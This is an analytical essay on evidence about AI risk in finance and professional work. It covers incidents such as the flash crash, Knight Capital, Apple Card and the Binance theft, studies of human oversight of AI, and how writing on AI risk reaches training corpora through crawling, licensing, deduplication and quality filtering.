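This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the first contracts and were soon reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few buyers were keeping the contracts. The program finished selling in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of as many contracts, the same fund had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the sale had taken more than five hours.

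The fund was not the only seller. In the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m., its program sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors changing their longer-term positions sold more than 80,000 in total, while similar investors bought only about 50,000. The 80,000 appears to include the fund's sales. If so, the fund sold slightly more than the 30,000 gap between those sales and purchases, but less than half of the total sold. MarketWatch's headline is therefore too simple. The regulators' own lesson was that automating a large sale "can trigger extreme price movements" when a market is under stress.

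*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analyses transactions from the day of the crash and the three days before it. It finds that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. These traders and slower intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

Their paper and the official report are not independent sources. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the paper, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. A commentary that cites both therefore relies largely on one analysis. Some details also remain in dispute. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders designed to trade immediately, while a later academic study found that half of its orders were designed to do so.

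The crash is good evidence that simple automated rules can interact badly, but it isn't direct evidence about systems that learn. Such a system might detect the falling price and stop, or it might learn to sell before everyone else.

### Knight Capital's faulty order router

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error on 1 August 2012. The firm's router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, was supposed to stop when an order had been filled. It kept sending orders because a known coding defect prevented it from recognising filled ones, according to *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, UNSW's copy of the regulator's announcement.

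The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. The SEC also found that, before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error. Nobody acted on them that day. The emails were not designed as alerts, but they gave the firm a chance to prevent the loss.

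The SEC charged Knight with inadequate controls on its market access. Calling Knight's error an AI failure could lead a bank to take the wrong precautions. Testing a model for bias or invented facts would not have caught the error, but a hard limit on the total value of Knight's orders might have stopped its order router early.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and a "black box" algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap between his own limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, reviewed both cases and raised the women's limits within days. The increases are easy to mistake for an admission of discrimination.

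The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed Goldman Sachs's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, using factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

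The department used regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors. In its simplest form, the calculation would be:

credit limit = a + b × (applicant is a woman) + c × (credit characteristics)

If b is close to zero, the bank treats women and men with the same credit records alike. Women could still receive lower limits on average if past discrimination had left them with weaker records. The department raised this problem and warned that its findings did not mean access to credit was equal. It published no estimate of b, so outsiders can't judge how precise the result was.

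The investigators criticised the bank for leaving customers without explanations and making them wait six months to appeal. They did not say whether the bank's "statistical model" used machine learning. Commentators can fairly use Apple Card as an example of how unexplained decisions cause distrust, but the case does not prove that the algorithm was biased or that credit algorithms in general are fair.

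### The Hong Kong deepfake fraud

In January 2024 a finance employee at a multinational company authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (roughly US$26 million) after a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) quotes a police officer saying that everyone in the meeting except the employee was fake. The fraudsters had made deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, from video and audio on YouTube.

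According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a lawmaker in June 2024, the fraud began with an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer, who invited the employee to a meeting to discuss confidential transactions. The fraudsters played a recording, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

The use of a recording affects what other companies should do. An unexpected question would probably have exposed the recording, but a system that imitates someone live might be able to answer it. Accounts that describe a conversation with a deepfake make the technology of early 2024 look more capable than the police evidence suggests.

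The lawmaker had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong within a year. The police had recorded three deepfake fraud cases since they began separate statistics in 2023. One of the other two involved HK$200,000 in loans, and the second a payment of nearly HK$4 million. Hong Kong had 20,760 deception cases of all kinds in the first half of 2025, according to a later government reply, also labelled *LCQ9*, from October that year. The police count misses frauds that victims did not report or recognise, and the study may have included failed attempts, so both could be right, but three cases are too few to show a trend.

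### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Commentators blamed AI before the company published its findings. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that the attack might involve an engineer's compromised laptop. On the same day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning that more AI hacking would follow.

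Binance published a fuller account on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence:

- In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
- In September a false recruiter approached another engineer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
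- On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets.

The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denied.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that AI played a small part in the Binance hack. He told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the new element was the AI Binance itself was running, rather than any AI the attackers had. In his view, none of the other steps needed a model. His company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in how people understand attacks that use false interviews. However, his main advice, to run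 unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine (a temporary computer simulated in software), doesn't require his product.

Segal's argument is persuasive but incomplete. The attackers could have used AI even for steps that didn't need it, such as using a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages. It is also unclear whether they could have reached the two developers without Binance's tool. Answering that would require a record of what the tool did and which systems it had permission to enter.

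Meanwhile, a general opinion had become a cause. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reported that he was "blaming AI" for the breach, then discussed the consequences of "the attribution to AI tools". The quoted remark does not say that AI caused this particular theft. (The article also calls it a nine-figure breach, although $6.3 billion has ten figures.)

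Such a claim can seem stronger when its source looks official. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (OECD, 2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor and covers earlier thefts totalling over $600 million. A program wrote the entry's summary, which credits AI with "enabling large-scale attacks". The explanation below the summary lists the sale of deepfake tools among the uses of AI that "directly caused" financial harm, but those tools may have played no part in these thefts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns readers not to report the monitor's information as the OECD's official view. Readers of a commentary that cites only "OECD, 2026" would not see that warning.

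### Similar models and shared suppliers

Official reports on AI and financial stability mostly discuss events that have not happened. They warn that firms using similar models might all buy or sell together, and that an outage at one major supplier might disrupt many firms at once.

A short calculation explains the concern about similar models. Suppose that N firms trade, that each firm's net orders vary by a standard deviation of σ, and that every pair of firms has a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their combined orders is:

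σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

With 100 independent firms (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of total demand is 10σ. At a correlation of 0.25 it is about 51σ, or about five times as large. The formula doesn't show how much AI raises the correlation, if at all. Firms can also trade alike because they follow the same human-written strategy.

Firms also don't need to use the same model to act together. During the flash crash, many trading firms had their own rules for pausing when prices moved too far. The same price falls triggered many of these rules, and a significant number of firms left the market at once.

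The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) that widespread use of common models and data could increase correlations and amplify market stress. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 described how AI could improve risk management but also make markets faster and less transparent. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee likewise wrote that AI could make markets more efficient but could also lead firms to act together in ways that reduce stability.

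These are claims about what could happen under certain conditions. A commentator who writes that shared models "amplify market stress" has dropped the word "could" and presented a scenario as a finding. The reference would still lead to a real report containing nearly the same sentence, so a quick check might miss the change.

The evidence on supplier concentration is somewhat firmer. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named. These figures don't measure how much damage an outage would cause, because a firm might be able to switch suppliers within an hour, or might use the model only to summarise meetings.

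Experiments on whether AI models trade alike have had mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding, in which investors can follow their own information or the crowd. The models relied on their own information more than human participants had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. This counts against the simplest version of the concern, but the experiment did not test what happens when many firms' models receive the same information and make the same mistake.

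Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied a different risk in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated market, trading programs that learned by trial and error earned profits above the competitive level without communicating with one another. One cause was a shared bias in how the programs learned, so similarity did matter. Both studies used artificial markets, which can show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it operates in real trading.

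### Why few failures become public

A bank that discovers a faulty model can usually correct it privately, and supervisors often keep their findings confidential. In its Apple Card report, for example, New York's regulator says it had found and remedied "a variety of improper lending practices" in examinations of other lenders over the previous year, but it does not name the lenders.

Even public investigations leave out details. The flash crash report does not identify the fund that made the large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues had to group individual trading accounts into categories because the data were highly confidential, and the CFTC reviewed their results before release. Hong Kong's police did not name the company that lost HK$200 million.

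Employees may also have reasons to stay silent. Segal points out that someone who falls for a fake job interview can't report it without admitting to having looked for another job. He had no information that this happened at Binance, but the incentive exists at any company.

The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that AI in finance is safe, and equally weak evidence of a large hidden problem. In October 2025 the FSB reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked agreed definitions and comparable data, so even supervisors may not know how common failures are.

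### The case for warning from scenarios

Regulators can't put off decisions about a rare crisis until they have good statistics, because the data arrive only after the damage. If a crisis has a 2% chance each year, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing none in ten years, so regulators would learn little about the risk from a decade without one.

Scenarios can also identify a real mechanism in advance. In 2008, two years before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the economists Huang and Wang published a model in which a sudden excess of sell orders crashes a market without any bad news about the assets. Dealers in the model find it costly to be in the market all the time, so they keep too little capacity to absorb a large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that intermediaries' limited holdings on the day of the flash crash were consistent with this theory.

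A 2007 model by Weill fitted less well. In that model, intermediaries start buying only during the recovery, but the trading records showed them buying as prices fell. Both models were reasonable before the crash, and researchers needed data to tell which described it better. Hindsight also favours successful warnings, since commentators have less reason to mention scenarios that never happened.

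A scenario is most useful when its author states the assumptions and the evidence that would count against it. For the claim about similar models, that evidence could be trading records showing that firms with the same supplier trade no more alike than other firms. Some precautions are worthwhile before anyone has such records. Five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The pauses applied whether the orders came from a person, a simple program or a system that learns.

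## Mitigation lists that fit any system

Articles about AI risk often end with advice to keep a human in the loop, train users and monitor the system. A mitigation list is generic if it names no system, failure or measured effect. A substitution test can identify a generic list by checking whether the advice would read the same for a different system, profession and failure.

The trading pauses that the SEC approved after the flash crash are specific to financial markets, and nobody could apply a rule about share prices to a chatbot that drafts discharge summaries. By contrast, Ghasemi and colleagues, in their review of ChatGPT in health care, write that "ensuring patient safety involves addressing ChatGPT's limitations and promoting responsible use". The same sentence could be written about an autopilot by changing "patient" to "passenger" and "ChatGPT" to "the autopilot".

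### Six recommendations from medicine and law

Most of the reviews that Yarar and colleagues collected called for human oversight, and most called for guidelines, though none tried to write any. Guidance for lawyers can be just as general. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites guidance from the American Bar Association and four states, all of which tells lawyers to understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients. A hospital could give surgeons the same instruction about a robot, although the legal guidance does make a particular person responsible.

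Other recommendations are more specific. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, propose making it mandatory to check legal AI systems' answers against sources. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in diagnosis, suggests that hospital units that use AI should regularly test how well their doctors perform without it. The table compares these recommendations with two from Artsi and colleagues, whose article on language models in clinics pairs risks with safeguards.

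| Source | Recommendation | Failure named | Who is responsible | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Professional oversight and verification | None | "Professionals" | No |
| Artsi and colleagues | Have the model recheck each claim before answering | Invented facts | Nobody named | Yes |
| Artsi and colleagues | Send low-confidence answers to a clinician | Overconfidence | Clinicians | No |
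| Sánchez | Test doctors' performance without AI | Loss of skill | Units that use AI | No |
| *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* | Understand the system's capabilities and limits | None | The lawyer | No |
| John and colleagues | Require checks against sources | Confident wrong answers | Nobody named | No |

An automated check is the only listed mitigation with a measured effect. Artsi and colleagues report that it raised the share of correct items from 17% to 36% on questions that ask for a list. Most items were still wrong, and the questions came from Wikidata, a general database, rather than from medicine.

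Artsi and colleagues call human review "essential" but give no figure for how many errors it catches. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) likewise presents lawyers as essential checks on AI and, in the same sentence, warns that routine delegation weakens their legal reasoning.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Researchers have studied human oversight more than most other items on these lists. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed a task. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is what most lists mean by oversight.

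The team expressed the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The result depended on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, slightly worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, oversight will become less reliable as models overtake the people checking them.

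Most of those systems were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, covers generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

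Average performance is an incomplete measure of a safeguard. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the few errors that could kill someone. Researchers have to test what reviewers do when the AI is wrong to find out whether they stop those errors.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9%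 for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

That difference is an average over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three with altered advice, it was about 28 points on those. Some of the gap may exist because the unaltered advice helped the comparison group. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped even though it did not fully protect the doctors. Artsi and colleagues list AI-literacy training as a leading safeguard against this problem.

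Other experiments also found that people often follow bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors made teaching decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong in 66.0% of cases, and workers recruited online were wrong in 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made fewer mistakes on these questions.

Showing a model's reasoning may not protect doctors from its biased answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that doctors' answers often failed to improve, or got worse, after they saw a biased answer from a model, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not remove the effect. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 6 to 5,868.

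*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had a more encouraging result. In the study, people checked whether court rulings against parties who had not responded to a lawsuit met a set of requirements. The AI did better than unassisted people on every requirement. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. On most requirements they matched or beat the AI, contrary to the average pattern in the meta-analyses.

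*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. The paper attributes this to overreliance, but accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong, so many participants might have missed those questions anyway.

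These problems also arise without AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. He also points out that someone can satisfy a rule requiring a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers took a similar shortcut, assuming that an AI's code was correct if it passed automated tests.

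### The Swedish mammography trial

Human oversight can also be specific and tested. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI system, Transpara 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also used the AI to help find cancers.

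Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The detection figures count cancers found at screening as a share of those plus interval cancers, which appear between screenings. For every 1,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers and missed 1.55 that appeared later:

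6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI, the numbers were 5.0 and 1.76. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 additional cancers found at screening. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, although the trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure. The evidence for better detection is strong. The benefit to patients is less certain, because some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women, and the trial did not measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

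The trial also didn't isolate the radiologists' contribution, because it had no AI-only group. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The two results are compatible, because AI can improve detection overall while making readers less likely to find the cancers it misses.

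Even a tested arrangement needs checking again when the software or the images change. The study of Transpara versions found that the older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer one to 93.5%. Updating the software would therefore change which women have a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 British sites, where the threshold for flagging a case needed adjusting because the images differed from earlier ones.

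### Calculating the errors that remain

If a model makes errors in a share e of its outputs and a reviewer catches a share c of those errors, the share of outputs that still contain errors is:

e × (1 − c)

Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of documents and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Out of 10,000 documents, 500 contain errors, the reviewer corrects 300, and the remaining 200, or 2% of the total, reach someone who may rely on them.

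This assumes that she reads every document and never introduces an error into a correct one. If she reads a random half, 3.5% of documents still contain errors. If she reads them all but wrongly changes 2% of the 9,500 correct documents, she adds 190 errors and the total rises to 390, or 3.9%. Her review would create as many errors as it removed if she wrongly changed about 3.2% of the correct documents.

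The catch rate matters just as much. In the tutoring experiment, tutors were right in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong. At that rate, 3.3% of documents would still contain errors instead of 2%. A rate from an experiment could also be too optimistic. Experiments usually contain far more AI errors than a professional sees at work, and a reviewer who sees 19 good answers for every bad one may well become less careful.

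A single catch rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries of real cases were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. Suppose 100 of the 500 errors are invented cases and the other 400 are misdescriptions of real ones. A lawyer who catches 95% of the invented cases and half of the misdescriptions has an overall catch rate of 59%, but 200 of the 205 errors she misses are misdescriptions.

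To make this calculation possible, an author who recommends human review has to report:

- how often a named system errs on a named task
- who reviews its output, and what share of it
- what share of each serious type of error they catch
- how often they change a correct output to a wrong one

None of the table's recommendations for human review includes these numbers. Automated safeguards sometimes have at least a catch rate. Artsi and colleagues describe a filter that caught 91.9% of harmful medical responses, although about 19% of the responses it flagged were false alarms. The calculation was unnecessary in the Swedish trial, which measured the result directly. Screening missed 19.5% of cancers with AI and 26.2% without.

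### The case for general lists

Broad advice can still be useful when each item is an action that someone either performs or doesn't. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist applies to almost any operation, and the team uses it to confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and the site before the first incision. "Responsible use" is too vague to tick off in this way, but "Open every cited case and read the passage" would suit a checklist for any legal AI tool.

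The evidence may also support only general advice. Specific advice dates quickly, so a warning about one version of ChatGPT may be useless a year later. Some professional duties, such as a lawyer's duty to check citations, apply whatever the system's error rate.

This is a good defence of giving the advice, but not of implying that it works. Authors can say that nobody has measured its effect, as Sánchez does for his own suggestions.

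It is also unclear what makes people check. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The researchers conclude that checking is often a reaction to bad experiences. If so, concrete examples might work better than general reminders. But checking could also be the cause, because students who check more will find more fabricated citations.

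### Efforts to match safeguards with evidence

Some recent authors do connect safeguards to evidence. A table by Artsi and colleagues shows how far researchers have tested the safeguards against each risk. For invented facts and other technical faults, the entry is "controlled benchmarks & limited production pilots". That one entry covers four techniques, so a hospital can't tell from the table which of them anyone has tried in practice.

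Sánchez grades individual claims instead. He calls a claim "demonstrated" if at least one suitable randomised or prospective study supports it, and a "signal" if it rests on a single study or a weak design. Untested explanations are "hypotheses", and his own recommendations are "proposals". He also traced figures in other reviews back to the original studies. But he chose the studies by himself, so another reviewer might have graded some claims differently.

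One of his proposals is for hospitals to measure oversight by recording how often doctors overrule the AI. This figure is hard to interpret because a rate near zero might mean that doctors accept everything or that the AI is nearly always right. He therefore recommends studying it alongside clinical audits rather than using it alone to judge performance.

In law, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the legal system prescribes procedures where it lacks evidence. Lawyers are told to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently, but there is little research on how to do so. Legal aid programmes are supposed to track their own error rates, though they are least able to fund this. The paper proposes shared measures of error, regularly updated tests and software for running them on private data, so that each office need not design its own.

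## How this literature reaches training corpora

Writing about AI risk reaches AI developers by four main routes. Some archives offer their contents for bulk download, web crawlers copy openly available pages, research groups assemble collections of scholarly text, and publishers sell licences. One article can arrive by several routes. Developers then remove duplicates, filter the rest and often repeat the documents they consider best.

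### Archives and scholarly collections

PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team searched for fabricated references, has long been a source of training text. *Common Corpus* (2025) notes that the Pile, an earlier open corpus, included articles from PubMed Central and arXiv. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, which includes medical articles from PubMed Central, papers from arXiv's bulk download service and other research from peS2o, a collection of text from open-access PDFs. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) explains that PubMed Central also holds articles under restrictive terms. The Common Pile leaves those out.

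The Common Pile also contains court records from the Caselaw Access Project, which covers 40 million pages of American decisions, and about 900,000 cases from CourtListener, the archive that the Free Law Project uses to check citations. The team collected its text in late 2024, so the corpus could include the 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca*. A model trained on that decision would learn about the invented cases from the judge's findings. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of German text, lists collections of decisions from six German federal courts among its references.

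Kandpal and colleagues name no archive of company filings in the overview of their 30 sources, but specialised corpora do include such filings. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) describes a corpus of 400 million tokens (words or word fragments) used to further train an existing model. The corpus consists of annual reports, quarterly reports and proxy statements that 1,000 companies filed with the SEC over ten years. Such filings contain what companies disclose about themselves, so they are a poor substitute for supervisors' confidential findings.

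Research groups also gather papers through catalogues. *Common Corpus* found its scientific papers through OpenAlex, the largest open catalogue of scientific documents. Kandpal's team rejected OpenAlex because its licence information can be wrong. They call the underlying problem "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence its owner never gave.

### Web crawls

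Most training text comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released the model's training data. Web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied the web since 2007, make up 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the main training mix. Another 13.6% comes from academic PDFs that the institute's own crawler collected, mainly from research sites and paper repositories. The rest is mostly code and mathematics.

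The web route brings in journal articles as well as news stories, blog posts and law firms' client notes. The institute's crawler did not bypass paywalls, so it could collect a subscription article only if someone had posted a free copy.

### Licensing deals

Publishers can sell access to articles that crawlers can't reach. Taylor & Francis signed a $10 million deal in 2024 that let Microsoft train language models on part of its library, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025). Taylor & Francis's parent company, Informa, sold $75 million of data access that year. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that Wiley had licensed content, including other publishers' work, to "a large tech company" in a $20 million project.

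Newer licensing deals are often for retrieval rather than training. STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* reports that training deals had emerged by 2023 and that retrieval licences are a growing part of the market. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In October 2026 six publishers, including Sage and the BMJ Group, agreed to share more than 20 million papers with the Swedish company Redpine. The papers will be available to AI agents, and Redpine will pay the publishers and authors per use, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026).

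Licensing deals could give AI systems more of the original studies, many of which are behind paywalls. But a licence for a whole journal would also cover its editorials and reviews.

### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe the training text of their closed models in broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed data, and don't publish the documents. Outsiders know about some sources only because a publisher announced a sale. Those announcements usually include the price and sometimes the buyer, but not a list of articles.

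Nobody outside these companies can therefore check whether a particular commentary is in their corpora. Open corpora are the best available guide, although closed developers may choose and filter their text quite differently.

### Removing copies

The table shows how many documents remained after each stage of preparing the *Olmo 3* training mix.

| Stage | Web pages | Academic PDFs |
|---|---|---|
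| Collected | 252.6 billion | 238 million |
| After text extraction and first filters | 38.8 billion | 160 million |
| After removing copies | 9.7 billion | 156 million |
| After removing private information | No separate stage | 148 million |
| After further filters | No separate stage | 108 million |
| In the final mix | 3.15 billion | 83.8 million |

After the team removed duplicates, 54% of the remaining PDFs reached the final mix, compared with 32% of the web pages. An academic paper that got this far was therefore more likely than an ordinary web page to reach the final mix, even though the PDFs still had two more stages of filtering to pass.

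Developers remove copies (deduplication) because a model gains little from reading the same text many times. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, they estimate how much two documents overlap:

J = word sequences in both documents / word sequences in either document

A value of 1 means that the documents contain the same sequences. Kandpal and colleagues used a related rule, treating two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences.

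Deduplication removes repeated text but not repeated claims. The Olmo team also deleted repeated passages within and between documents, but only those of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. A sentence stating that 40% of AI-written discharge summaries contain hallucinations is much shorter. If nine commentaries repeat that figure in their own words, all nine can stay in the corpus.

### Quality filters and upsampling

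After removing duplicates, developers usually score documents for quality with a small, fast model. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web corpus, a large language model first rated 500,000 documents for educational value. The developers trained a smaller model to imitate those ratings, ran it on the whole collection and dropped every document scoring below 3 out of 5. This removed 92% of the text, according to *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie, 2025).

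The Olmo team trained its filter on examples of good and bad text. The good examples were mostly conversations with chatbots, plus answers from ELI5, an online forum for simple explanations, while the bad examples came from ordinary web pages. Neither kind of filter checks whether a claim is true or whether a reference exists.

Upsampling gives the highest-scoring documents extra weight. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the team discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to six times in a training run of one trillion tokens. The Olmo team also changed the balance between sources, raising academic PDFs from 10.4% of the available text to 13.6% of the final mix.

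### Whether filters favour reviews over evidence

Filters that look for explanatory writing might keep more reviews than research papers, because reviews explain a subject in orderly prose, while research papers give methods, tables and exceptions. Touchent and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They divided about 4.5 million PubMed Central articles into 133 million paragraphs and used a model to label each paragraph by type and score its educational value from 1 to 5.

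| Type of paragraph | Share scoring 4 |
|---|---|
| Review | 86.9% |
| Study | 78.7% |
| Clinical case | 57.0% |

Reviews have only a small advantage over studies. If a corpus began with equal numbers of review and study paragraphs and kept only those scoring 4, reviews would rise from 50% to about 52% of the total. If the studies were replaced with clinical cases, reviews would rise to 60%. This larger advantage is more worrying for evidence about AI failures, because a first-hand account of a chatbot harming a patient would probably read like a clinical case. The filter in *Biomed-Enriched* also keeps paragraphs that score 3, so its actual effect could be smaller.

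Commentaries may not share the advantage. Only 2.1% of paragraphs about administration, policy and general communication scored 4. These paragraphs can come from any type of article, so the figure doesn't measure editorials specifically. But many editorials on AI risk discuss policy, so a filter of this kind might discard much of their text.

Other filters remove some raw evidence directly. The Olmo team dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, which would exclude some data supplements but few ordinary research articles. It also removed documents that linked sensitive information to a named person, as a leaked hospital record would, unless they were a type meant for publication, such as a case report.

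Style alone can also change whether a filter accepts a document. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three filters on 100,000 web documents that a language model had rewritten to read like Wikipedia while keeping the same information. All three gave the rewritten versions higher average scores, and about 5–7% of documents went from rejected to accepted. These figures are approximate because the rewriting may have introduced some errors. A well-organised review with weak evidence could benefit in the same way, although nobody appears to have tested this on articles about AI risk.

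Filters of this kind also change which subjects a corpus covers. *Organize the Web* (2025) found that two common quality filters shifted the mix of topics and formats. Developers have reasons to filter even more strictly. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), models trained on text selected by stricter teaching standards scored higher on average than a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, though each comparison used a single training run.

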